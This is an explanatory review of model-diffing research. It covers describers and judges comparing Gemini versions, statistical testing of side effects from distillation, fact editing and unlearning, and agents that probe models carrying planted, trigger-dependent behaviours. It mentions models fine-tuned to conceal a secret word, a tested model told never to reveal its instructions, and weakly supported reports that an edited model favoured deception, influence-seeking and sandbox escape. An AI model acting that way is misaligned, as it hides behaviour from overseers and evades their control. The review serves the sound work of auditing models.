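The third experiment compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. The researchers had not planted a behaviour and had no list of right answers. Both methods found that the preview used more structured formatting, while the stable version wrote in a more continuous, conversational style.

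| Method | Hypothesis about the preview | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Language model | Uses clear formatting, headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| SAE | Uses more of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| SAE | Uses more section headings and lists | 78.7% | 72.4% |
| SAE | Uses more mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting | 78.7% | 18.8% |

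Formatting is easy to count without a judge. The researchers found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. The share with equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The increase in tables, 13.2 percentage points, is close to the 11.4% frequency the judge reported. This is good evidence that the judge can measure a behaviour this concrete.

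Most of the other hypotheses were less reliable. Average accuracy was 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the SAE method, whereas both methods averaged more than 87% on the two model organisms. Two versions of a commercial model probably differ in subtler ways than a model and a heavily altered copy, so success with model organisms may overstate how well these methods work on ordinary updates.

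Kempf and colleagues call the differences previously undocumented, but Google's engineers may have known about them or intended them. Formatting is also an obvious thing to check, and the raters gave the hypothesis about tables the lowest possible score for interest. The researchers did not report what the describer would have guessed without reading the replies, so the experiment does not show that finding the difference in tables required an open-ended search.

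### Broad and narrow descriptions

Across the three experiments, the two methods had similar ratings for accuracy, frequency and interest, so SAEs did not show the advantage they had in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, which the three raters also scored from 1 (single words or punctuation) to 5 (broad tendencies). The language-model method's average score ranged from 3.8 to 4.3 across the experiments, and the SAE method's from 2.4 to 3.5.

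For example, both methods detected the tables in Gemini's replies. The language-model method's description, "Uses tables to present organized and structured information", scored 3.0 for abstraction, while the SAE method's description, about pipes and hyphens, scored 1.33. Most people would find the first more useful, but the second is easier to check because a short program can count the characters. The SAE method also detected the extra mathematical notation. The language-model method captured this only indirectly, by reporting that the stable version lacked advanced formatting, but it also found changes that don't depend on particular words, such as made-up facts.

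The researchers also tried comparing the models token by token. They fed the same reply to both models and looked for "fork tokens", places where the models strongly disagreed about what should come next. The score for each position was

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. The entropies, H₁ and H₂, measure how spread out each model's probabilities are. The score is highest where each model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, but those tokens differ between the models. The researchers then had each model continue the text 20 times from a high-scoring point. In a reply about anniversary messages, the preview version always began with a heading and the stable version always began with bold text. Most of the other differences were just as small, which suggests that looking at single tokens makes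 it hard to see broader behaviour.

### BehaviorBox, SLED and VERBA

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, compared how well two models predict existing text. They took about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other documents, and combined an embedding of each word in its context with the probability that each model gave it. They trained an SAE on the results and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label groups of words that one model predicted better. The chat version of Llama-2-7B was worse than the base version at predicting the collection as a whole, but it was better in 17 of the 26 groups where the two differed, many involving dialogue or common phrases. Because these differences may not carry over to what a model writes, Tjuatja and Neubig also tested eight hypotheses about which of two models would use a certain string, such as a tab or a comma, more often when writing freely.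 Six of the eight were correct.

*Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning* (Malladi, Menon and colleagues, 2025) presents SLED, a method that compares two classifiers using inputs it creates itself. SLED starts with random inputs and adjusts them until the classifiers agree or disagree, while keeping them similar to ten real examples. A language model then describes what distinguishes the inputs that produce agreement from those that produce disagreement. One explanation was that two hate-speech detectors disagree about frustrated, sarcastic or ironic criticism of society. SLED can look for disagreements that a fixed test set lacks. For text, however, it can only choose from sentences that a language model wrote for categories the model had listed itself, so the describing model's prior expectations limit what SLED can find. People who read the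 explanations correctly predicted the classifiers' behaviour 63.5% of the time.

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) compares small classifiers that are about equally accurate but make different predictions. One language model reads rows of data with both classifiers' answers and describes how the classifiers differ. A second language model then uses the description and one classifier's answers to predict the other's. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the second model was right up to 80% of the time, but copying the answers it was given would score 75% to 80%. The cases where the classifiers disagree are more informative, because copying would get all of them wrong. On data about blood donors, the best descriptions led to correct predictions in 70% of those cases, and in 75% when the describing model could also read the trees' rules.

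### Reading internal activity

Methods that read a model's internal activity can look for differences that its replies do not show. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-9b-it with a fine-tuned variant using crosscoders, networks that separate the features two models share from those specific to one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a network that describes internal activity in words, trained so that a second network can reconstruct the activity from the description. They gave a model and its fine-tuned copy the same neutral prompt, subtracted one model's activity from the other's, and had the network describe the difference. For most of the copies that had learned to conceal a secret word, the descriptions revealed it. The clearest signals came from tokens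 before the user's prompt, so the researchers did not need a revealing question or even a reply. On three models with emergent misalignment, the method scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 for identifying what the fine-tuning had done. An agent that could only ask up to five questions and read the replies scored 1.80, and the best method, which also uses internal activity, scored 3.55. These methods might have found the assumption about the user's gender, although Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not test that model. They require access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers do not have for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

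## Finding side effects of distillation, editing and unlearning

A developer who modifies a model knows the change's intended effect but not its side effects. Pope and colleagues built a system that compares free-form replies from the original and modified models and tests each reported difference statistically. They applied it to distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs; knowledge editing, which alters a model's internal numbers to replace individual facts; and unlearning, which tries to remove a subject from a model without retraining it from scratch.

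### Comparing replies in the same context

The prompts come from three existing collections. Persona has 1,000 statements for each of 135 traits and views, and the models discuss whether they would say each one. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. BOLD has 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia for the models to complete.

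Both models answer the same prompts, which the system groups before comparing any replies. Without grouping, 20 random BOLD prompts might be about actors, churches and nurses, and a behaviour that appears only in replies about churches could show up once or not at all. The system embeds the BOLD and TruthfulQA prompts and uses k-means to divide them into 50 and 15 groups respectively. For Persona, it uses the dataset's 135 existing categories. Pope and colleagues call each group a context. Kempf and colleagues clustered the differences instead of the prompts.

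For each context, the describer, GPT-5, reads 20 replies from each model and writes one hypothesis of up to 100 words, mainly about content rather than style. Every so often, the system summarises the earlier hypotheses and tells the describer to look for something else. The judge, a cheaper model called Qwen3-Next, reads the hypothesis and one held-out prompt with its reply, but isn't told which model wrote the reply. It gives a score from 0 (definitely the modified model) to 100 (definitely the original). The whole process costs about nine cents per hypothesis. Replies stop after 112 tokens, so the system can't detect changes that appear only later in an answer.

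### From scores to a p-value

Suppose the judge scores three replies from the original model at 80, 60 and 55, and three from the modified model at 70, 40 and 30. Pairing each original reply with each modified one gives nine pairs, and the original scores higher in seven. The AUC is this share, 7/9 or about 0.78, with any tie counted as half. The name is short for "area under the curve", after a graph that gives the same number. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and it would be 1 if every original reply scored higher than every modified one.

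The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability of an AUC at least this high if the scores had nothing to do with which model wrote the replies. In that case, all 20 ways of assigning three of the six scores to each model would be equally likely. Four of them give an AUC of at least 7/9 (0.78), so the p-value is 4/20 = 0.2. An AUC of 0.78 from six replies is therefore weak evidence.

With more replies, a much lower AUC is enough. If the judge scores N replies, half from each model, the lowest significant AUC is roughly

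0.5 + z / √(3N)

where z is larger for stricter tests. At the strictest threshold for 135 hypotheses, z is about 3.4, and the required AUC falls from 0.68 with 120 replies to 0.60 with 400.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A system that tests 135 hypotheses needs a stricter threshold than one that tests a single hypothesis. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false finding. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often stricter than necessary, for example when researchers screen many chemicals and will examine the promising ones again. They proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead:

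FDR = expected value of V / R

R is the number of findings, and V is the number of false findings. The ratio V/R counts as 0 when there are no findings.

Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with (i/m) × q, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It looks for the largest i whose p-value is no higher than its threshold, then accepts that hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value. Here is an invented example with five hypotheses and q = 0.05:

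| i | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first four hypotheses and Bonferroni accepts only the first. The second would pass Benjamini–Hochberg even with a p-value of 0.0205, above its own threshold, because the fourth still passes. To see why this is reasonable, suppose all five hypotheses were false. A cut-off of 0.039 would accept 5 × 0.039 = 0.195 of them on average. That is 4.9% of the four accepted, just within the 5% limit.

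The choice of procedure for correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's main conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of heart attack treatments. Three were significant under the Bonferroni correction. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, a fourth was also significant, showing that the new treatment reduced deaths. Their proof that the procedure controls the false discovery rate covers independent tests. Pope and colleagues' tests are fairly close to independent because they test one hypothesis per context, on that context's own prompts.

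### Recovering a planted persona

To test whether the system finds real differences, Pope and colleagues planted some. They compared two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, telling one to answer like someone with a particular trait or belief, such as a narcissist or a believer in Hinduism, and not to mention the instructions. They chose 36 personas concrete enough to show up in replies. For each one, they looked at hypotheses from the 35 contexts about other personas, so they might look for the Hindu persona in replies about music or gun rights. They repeated the test four times.

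On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed, with an AUC of 0.94. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each hypothesis described the planted persona. At least one did in every run, and on average 65% of the contexts produced a hypothesis that described it. In one example, the prompt was a statement that same-gender attraction is natural. The original model agreed and added that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions, while the modified model cited the Vedas. The describer wrote that the modified model answered "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

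The 65% figure is better evidence than the recovery in every run. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly matched only 5% of hypotheses to the persona, a set of 35 would still have an 83% chance of containing at least one false match. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, Gemini agreed with two of the researchers 83% and 77% of the time, and those two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time.

The planted instructions made the model speak as a person, whereas the original model could describe itself as a neutral AI, and the judge could often tell them apart by this difference alone. The high AUC therefore doesn't show that the judge recognised the personas. Hypotheses that missed the persona still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that found it. Pope and colleagues say the misses usually described related but less specific traits.

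Some personas were much harder to find than others. A desire to influence the world appeared in hypotheses from 88% of the other contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model tended not to adopt that persona. Support for gun rights appeared in 46%, mainly when the prompts touched on related subjects. Yet statements against LGBTQ rights were among the best prompts for revealing other personas, succeeding 87% of the time. A prompt bank may therefore need prompts that seem unrelated to the behaviour being investigated.

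### Three modified models

The table gives averages over three runs on real modifications. The last two columns cover only hypotheses that passed. The second-to-last column shows how well the judge could use them on held-out replies from the same context, and the last column shows how well it could use them on replies from other contexts.

| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses | Passed | AUC, same context | AUC, other contexts |
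|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
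| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The judge scored 120 replies per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning. Weaker differences could therefore pass in the unlearning test, but it still produced the fewest findings.

The distilled model was Llama 3.1 8B trained on step-by-step reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The original Llama often wandered into anecdotes and contradicted itself, and it sometimes endorsed harm. The distilled version stayed on the subject, described itself as an AI and rejected deception. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these values from DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on human feedback. If the original was the base Llama, which was trained only to continue text, almost any training on sensible answers might have had a similar effect.

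Free-form replies showed changes that yes-or-no questions did not show. Distillation raised the model's probability of agreeing with narcissistic statements by only 0.04, but the hypothesis about narcissism had an AUC of 0.90. The original model gave blunt answers mixed with flattery, while the distilled model analysed the statements step by step.

### Ten edited facts

For the editing experiment, Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B with ROME, a method that makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights. Two of the new answers were that Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, Albania, when he died, and that Mohammad Naseem lived in Tajikistan. The edits raised accuracy on the new answers from 36% to 98%. On yes-or-no persona questions, the average probability of agreement changed by only about 0.015.

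In longer replies, however, the edited model kept drifting towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. When it completed sentences about film and television actors, it described them as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. The hypothesis about actors had an AUC of 0.88 in its own context but only 0.56 elsewhere. The system's summary cites 30 hypotheses in support of the drift, so counting the hypotheses that pass would overstate the number of different behaviours.

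Pope and colleagues suspect that the edited facts spilled over into other subjects. Tirana and Tajikistan were among the new answers, though Belarus and the Soviet Union were not. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) partly supports this explanation. After ROME edits, a model answering a two-step question sometimes stopped at the edited fact instead of giving the final answer. The paper's measure of this error rose from 3.2% to as much as 55.8%. The paper suggests that an edit adds a strong competing signal without erasing the old fact. ROME can also damage a model more generally. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), edits to the older model GPT-2 XL raised its average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.80 to 44.51. Editing ten facts about Brazil and looking for a drift towards Brazil would help distinguish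 these explanations.

The summary also reports that the edited model was more willing to justify deception, seek influence and escape confinement. This would matter more than odd remarks about Albania, but the evidence in the published examples is much weaker. The hypotheses about maximising influence, escaping a sandbox and using deception had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.60 in their own contexts. In other contexts, the escape hypothesis had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

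### Forgetting Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books and compared it with the original to find which words depended on the books. They used GPT-4 to produce generic substitutes for about 1,500 distinctive terms, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They then trained the model to continue passages from the books as if it had never read them. Its scores on seven standard benchmarks changed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

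In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the model had also become less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the films, but they had to choose those subjects themselves. The ten or so BOLD hypotheses that passed Pope and colleagues' test don't mention Harry Potter. According to these hypotheses, the modified model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words, or gave vague or incorrect answers about people and institutions. Vagueness is a plausible side effect of training a model to prefer generic words. The effect was small, and the highest AUC was 0.644.

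No Persona hypothesis passed in any run, which Pope and colleagues take as evidence that the system doesn't report differences that don't exist. The result is reassuring but easy to get, since the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should give no findings at least 95% of the time when there are no real differences. The Persona hypotheses had an average AUC of 0.50, so there is also no sign of many small differences just below the threshold.

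The BOLD findings depend heavily on the judge. When Pope and colleagues tried two other models in that role, these were the average numbers of hypotheses that passed per prompt collection:

| Judge | Distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 52.7 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.3 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 44.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

Across the three collections, this makes about ten unlearning hypotheses for Qwen and only one or two for the others. Random mistakes wouldn't let a judge reliably separate two models without knowing which one wrote each reply, so Qwen's results are still evidence that the replies differed. But if other capable judges can't use these hypotheses to identify the models, the hypotheses may not state the difference very clearly.

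### What a validated hypothesis means

Pope and colleagues call a hypothesis validated if it passes the test, which means that the describer found it plausible and the judge could use it to identify the model. Some of its clauses may still be false. D5's judge decided whether a statement was true of a text, whereas this judge decides which model the text matches. The false discovery rate therefore limits the share of hypotheses that don't help to identify the model, but not the share that contain false claims.

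Suppose a hypothesis states that the modified model leaves blanks, gets dates wrong and flatters the user. Blanks appear in 20% of its replies and none of the original's, and the other two claims are false. If the judge recognises the blanks and gives all other replies the same score, the AUC is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

With 400 replies, the hypothesis would pass, including the false claims about dates and flattery. If wrong dates also appeared in 20% of the modified model's replies, independently of the blanks, and in none of the original's, then 36% of the modified model's replies would contain at least one of the two signs, and the AUC would rise to 0.68. A hypothesis that combines several differences is therefore more likely to pass than one with only one, and harder to interpret when it does.

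The published hypotheses show signs of this. Pope and colleagues wrote shorter versions of 14 validated hypotheses by hand and tested those too. Eleven of the shorter versions had a lower AUC than the originals, and the AUC for the one about narcissism fell from 0.90 to 0.75. Some decline is normal when researchers retest only the findings that passed, but the extra details probably also helped the judge. Testing each clause separately would show which ones matter.

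The test rejects a hypothesis that attributes each model's behaviour to the other. On TruthfulQA, the describer sometimes wrote about types of error in a way that reversed which model was more reliable. The AUC then fell below 0.5 and the hypothesis failed.

Other researchers use stricter standards. In its CHIVE project, Anthropic judges an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. If misleading parameter names cause a coding error, for example, renaming the parameters should prevent it. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checks predicted side effects against benchmark scores. Its method uses a crosscoder to find internal features that a modification strengthened or weakened, and a language model to name the subjects those features concern. On three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, the method was 92% to 98% accurate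 at predicting which school and university subjects the models would get worse at, compared with 47% for random guessing. The benchmark scores don't depend on the language model that names the subjects, but they can confirm side effects only in subjects the benchmark covers.

### Summaries that nobody tested

In the system's last step, GPT-5 reads all the validated hypotheses and sorts them into themes, citing the hypotheses behind each one. The themes are much easier to read than the bundled hypotheses, but the system doesn't test them statistically. Pope and colleagues leave that for future work.

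One theme in the distillation summary is that the model occasionally adopts the Chinese government's framing of issues. This would be an interesting trait to inherit from a Chinese model, and the summary cites six hypotheses as support. But one of the six mentions the "Chinese Dream" only briefly, after describing step-by-step reasoning, definitions of terms and advice about relationships, so the judge could have identified the model from the reasoning alone.

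The unlearning summary lists a theme about offensive or threatening content under safety. The only hypothesis it cites for this theme has an AUC of 0.57 and is mostly about music, celebrity gossip and K-pop. The hypothesis mentions one threatening quotation, which came from one of the 20 modified-model replies given to the describer.

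## Agents that choose their own prompts to compare models

Pope and colleagues could detect changes only in replies to the prompts they had collected. Kempf and colleagues missed a planted assumption about users' gender because few of their prompts brought it out. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published an alternative called a diffing agent, a describer that writes its own prompts. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools. This one questions two models, looks for a difference between their replies, and writes more prompts to test any difference it seems to find.

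### How a diffing agent works

The agent starts by sending both models one seed prompt, such as "What is the capital city of Australia?" It can request up to five replies from each model at a time, which shows how much a single model's replies vary. After the seed prompt, it can ask about anything. An agent comparing the two chatbots in the earlier example could ask about boiled eggs, then food poisoning, then painkillers, and find careless advice about doses.

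A run lasts at most ten turns. The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical and to reject this null hypothesis only on strong evidence, at the 5% significance level. A hypothesis must state what the difference is and when it occurs. The agent should test it on different prompts and look for cases where it fails. At the end, the agent reports either one difference, with counts of the replies that showed it, or that it found none.

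Google DeepMind repeats this with 50 seeds written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, five in each of ten categories, including coding, everyday advice and safety. The agent sees the models' replies but not their reasoning. Earlier prompts aren't in the models' context, so the agent would miss a difference that develops over a long conversation.

The agent acts as both describer and judge. The prompts it writes after forming a hypothesis serve as a kind of held-out data, but the agent picks them itself, knows which replies came from which model, and decides when to stop. With small samples, it may mistake chance for a real difference. If both models show a trait in half their replies, there is a 1 in 512 chance that all five replies from one model show it and none of the other's five do. An agent that looked at 100 unrelated traits like this would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one such split. Repeating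 the test on new prompts helps, but the agent lacks the kind of formal error control that Madras and colleagues developed for adaptive searches.

### Differences between Gemini models

Google DeepMind compared three pairs of Gemini models and got nearly 50 findings for each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro then chose the three most interesting:

| Models | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | When 2.5 Pro refuses requests about weapons or severe violence, it often adds suicide and crisis helplines. 3 Pro does so only if the user mentions self-harm. |
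| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | In enthusiastic scripts, reviews and diary entries, 3 Pro often inserts emojis, while 2.5 Pro uses capitals and exclamation marks. |
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | When asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers, the two models consistently choose different algorithms. |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 ends every reply with an extra line break, even when told not to. |
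| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 often follows newly written code with a heading about "key improvements", though there was nothing to improve on. |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 refuses unsafe requests with a stock phrase. 2.5 sometimes complies, and otherwise explains its refusal and offers alternatives. |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | 3 Flash always meets an exact word or character count, while 2.5 Flash often misses it. |
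| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | In stories about someone brave in a given profession, 3 Flash writes only male heroes and often names them Elias Thorne. 2.5 Flash varies both. |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash reads a single line break in a user's code as a space, and so overlooks an indentation error that 3 Flash catches. |

Google DeepMind reports that the findings held up in spot checks. Most are far more specific than the tables and headings that Kempf and colleagues found. A fixed prompt bank would almost certainly miss the Fibonacci difference, because a thousand ordinary prompts would hardly include several requests for a fast Fibonacci algorithm. The helpline finding is more useful, because it shows a developer both a fault and when it occurs. The extra line break, however, is in every reply, so any set of prompts would have revealed it.

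Several findings resemble the seed prompts, which include requests for instructions on hotwiring a car, the letter A exactly 50 times, the bug in a line of Python, and the voice of an "overly enthusiastic" customer service agent. These seeds may well have led to the findings about refusals, exact lengths, code and emojis. If so, the search still depends partly on a prompt bank, though the agents can go well beyond it.

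The Elias Thorne finding has some outside support. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories, and 26.5% of the stories contained the name "Elias". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used it about 10,750 times per million words, roughly 12 times as often as GPT-5.4-Mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used it nine times per million. But 404 Media reports that Elias Thorne also appears in stories by ChatGPT and other popular chatbots, so the name distinguishes 3 Flash from 2.5 Flash but is not unique to 3 Flash.

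### Comparing a model with itself

Google DeepMind also gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported would be false. Google DeepMind describes the false positive rate as low and expects that more work could reduce it further. But 50 runs are too few to establish a very low rate, because even if the true rate were 6%, there would be a 4.5% chance of seeing no false positives in 50 runs.

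This control tests whether the agent mistakes random variation for a difference, not whether it describes a real difference correctly. Two versions of Gemini differ in many ways, so the agent is more likely to get the details or conditions of a real difference wrong than to report one that doesn't exist.

### Planted behaviours with triggers

To test those details, Google DeepMind planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt has a certain property, called the trigger. The three behaviours were replying in French, never using the letter "e", and writing British instead of American English. Google DeepMind combined each with seven triggers:

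| Trigger | Seeds that contain it |
|---|---|
| The prompt is in English | 50 of 50 |
| It has fewer than 30 words | 50 of 50 |
| It gives a direct command | 34 of 50 |
| It contains a number or digit | 22 of 50 |
| It puts specific text in quotation marks | 6 of 50 |
| It mentions an animal | 4 of 50 |
| It contains spelling errors | 0 of 50 |

The simplest way to plant such a behaviour is to give the model a permanent hidden instruction, such as "if the prompt mentions an animal, reply in French". But the instruction can also change its replies to prompts without the trigger, and the agent might report a real difference that nobody planned. Google DeepMind therefore had another language model check each prompt for the trigger and added the instruction only when the trigger was present. Google DeepMind also told the model being tested never to reveal its instructions, since the agent could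 otherwise ask for them.

A language model scored each finding by adding two parts:

score = trigger (0, 0.25 or 0.5) + behaviour (0, 0.25 or 0.5)

Each part is worth 0.5 if the agent identified it exactly and 0.25 if it identified a narrower version, such as "cats" for "animals" or one British spelling for British English.

The agents often got full or partial marks. In one run, where the model replied in French to short prompts, the agent reported that the model switched to English between 175 and 180 characters. The real limit was 30 words, which is about the same length, and the finding scored 1. Another agent correctly reported that the model avoided the letter "e" when a prompt contained quotation marks. But when a model's use of British English depended on spelling errors in the prompt, which no seed contained, one agent reported only that the models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently,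 and scored 0.

An average score can hide what went wrong. A score of 0.5 could come from agents that always find the behaviour but never the trigger, or from agents that find both in half the runs and neither in the rest. The score also doesn't measure whether a finding is true, since a real difference that Google DeepMind didn't plant gets no credit.

### Why triggers are harder to find

Google DeepMind found that the agents were much better at identifying behaviours than triggers. It cautions that this may reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose, but there are also general reasons to expect it. An agent can identify the behaviour from a single reply in French. To find the trigger, it has to compare prompts that produce French with prompts that don't, and every prompt has many properties that could be responsible.

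Suppose a model replies in French to "What do cats eat?" The trigger could be cats, pets, animals, food, questions or short prompts. Ten more short questions about feeding cats would all produce French and rule out none of these. A French reply to a question about eagles would show that "cats" is too narrow. For the same reason, an agent that writes only in English can't discover that English is the trigger, because it never tests another language.

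*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) studies this problem with a guessing game. A model sees three examples of a hidden category, such as a bat, a seabird and a tarsier for "animals", and proposes more examples to learn whether they belong. The three examples come from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so the model's first guess is usually too narrow. If it guesses "vertebrates" and tries a horse, the answer will be yes whether the category is "vertebrates" or "animals". To tell the two apart, it has to try something its guess excludes, such as a beetle.

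GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of the 12 models in the study, found the category in 75% of games. Models that more often proposed examples they expected to fit succeeded less often (a correlation of −0.78). *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) found the same tendency in a similar game with numbers. Instructions to consider opposites or alternatives raised the models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

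Neither study tested diffing agents, which are already instructed to look for counterexamples. Overly narrow guesses also can't explain every missed trigger. In one run of a later test, the planted model changed its usual Python indentation only if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that the two models indented Python differently but didn't mention animals. This finding was too broad, because it was false for most Python code, and any request for Python code that didn't mention an animal could have exposed the mistake. It still scored 0.5 for the behaviour.

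### Comparison with an agent that sees one model

An agent that questions only one model needs half as many replies, so Google DeepMind tested whether comparing two models was worth the extra replies. It gave a nearly identical agent access to only the model with the planted behaviour. That agent often noticed obvious behaviours such as unexpected French, so Google DeepMind designed three subtler ones: reversing the model's usual choice between plain text and LaTeX for mathematics, reversing its usual Python indentation, and making replies about 10% longer. A language model rewrote the replies to add these changes while altering as little else as possible.

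The agent with two models scored higher on almost every combination of behaviour and trigger. Without a second model, there is nothing odd about a reply of 330 words, even if the original would have written 300. The comparison makes the difference visible, but five replies may still be too few to confirm it. If the length of replies to a prompt has a standard deviation of 45 words, the difference between two averages of five replies has a standard error of

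45 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 28 words

which is almost as large as the difference of 30 words.

The result applies to behaviours that Google DeepMind planted, and chose because they are hard to notice in one model. The score counts only these planted behaviours. In one run, the agent given a single model reported that nearly all the vampires and chefs in the model's stories were called Elias, and all the cats and dogs were called Barnaby. This report scored 0, though it resembles the Elias Thorne finding that Google DeepMind lists among its most interesting.

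### The missed assumption about gender

Google DeepMind also ran the diffing agent on the fine-tuned Gemma model that assumes its users are women. Both methods that Kempf and colleagues tried had failed to find this assumption, and the agent missed it too. The agent reported that the fine-tuned model wrote short single paragraphs where the original wrote long, structured answers. It also reported that the fine-tuned model offered help in conversations about safety without first pointing out that it was an AI, and answered logic puzzles without showing its work. Google DeepMind's checks confirmed several of these differences.

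Google DeepMind considers this a failure of the model organism, not of the agent. It suspects that fine-tuning slightly "lobotomizes" many such models, so the side effects stand out more than the planted behaviour. A commenter on the post quotes a training example, a plain one-paragraph answer about how much iron women need, and says the others look much the same. Training on such answers would teach the model their style along with the planted assumption that the user is female, which likely explains the side effects. The commenter suggests using a wider range of questions and having the original model write the answers, with an instruction that the user is female. The assumption would then be closer to the only difference between the two models.

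The defence is fair about the agents' accuracy, since they reported true differences, but it is less reassuring about their use in practice. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's style along with something more important, and a developer can't ensure that a dangerous change is the only one. The agents could have asked what to wear to a wedding, which does bring out the assumption, but nothing in the other replies gave them a reason to.

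The search design probably made this worse. Each run ends when the agent has validated one difference, and its instructions don't list what other runs have found. If short answers are the most obvious change, many of the 50 runs may end after validating only that. Google DeepMind could show its agents the earlier findings, much as Pope and colleagues show their describer its earlier hypotheses.

### Reach and frequency

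The agents' main advantage is that they can follow up on hints. Suppose a fault appears only in replies about beekeeping, and one prompt in 5,000 is about beekeeping. A random bank of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no beekeeping prompts, and would rarely contain enough to show a pattern. An agent that comes across one strange reply can immediately ask ten more questions about beekeeping.

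The disadvantage is that these agents' counts don't show how often users would meet the fault. That depends on what share of prompts contain the trigger and what share of replies to those prompts show the fault. An agent can't estimate the first share, because it wrote the prompts itself, and it can estimate the second only roughly. A behaviour that occurs in 55% of replies will still appear in five out of five about 5% of the time, and the agent may have kept to the wordings that produced the behaviour most often. Counting how many of the 50 runs reported a behaviour doesn't help either, since that number depends on the seeds and on what the agent tends to notice.

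Fixed prompts make such estimates possible. Kempf and colleagues could measure how often tables distinguished the two Gemini versions on WildChat prompts, and they could put the same prompts to the next version. If an agent that chooses its own prompts reports a fault in one version and not in the next, the fault may have gone, or the agent may have asked about something else. Hamilton and Mimno's figure of 26.5% is also easy to interpret, because they chose five prompts in advance and collected 1,000 stories per prompt from each model. It applies to those models and to requests as bare as "Write a story", not to everything people ask chatbots to write.

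A developer can combine the two approaches by letting agents search and then testing their hypotheses on prompts the agents didn't choose. Google DeepMind expects that using separate agents for search and validation would substantially reduce false positives. To measure the second share for a rare trigger, the developer would need prompts written to contain it. The developer can measure the first share without new replies from either model, by counting how many prompts in a large sample of real conversations contain the trigger.

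## How often reported behaviours are false: the DISCO experiments

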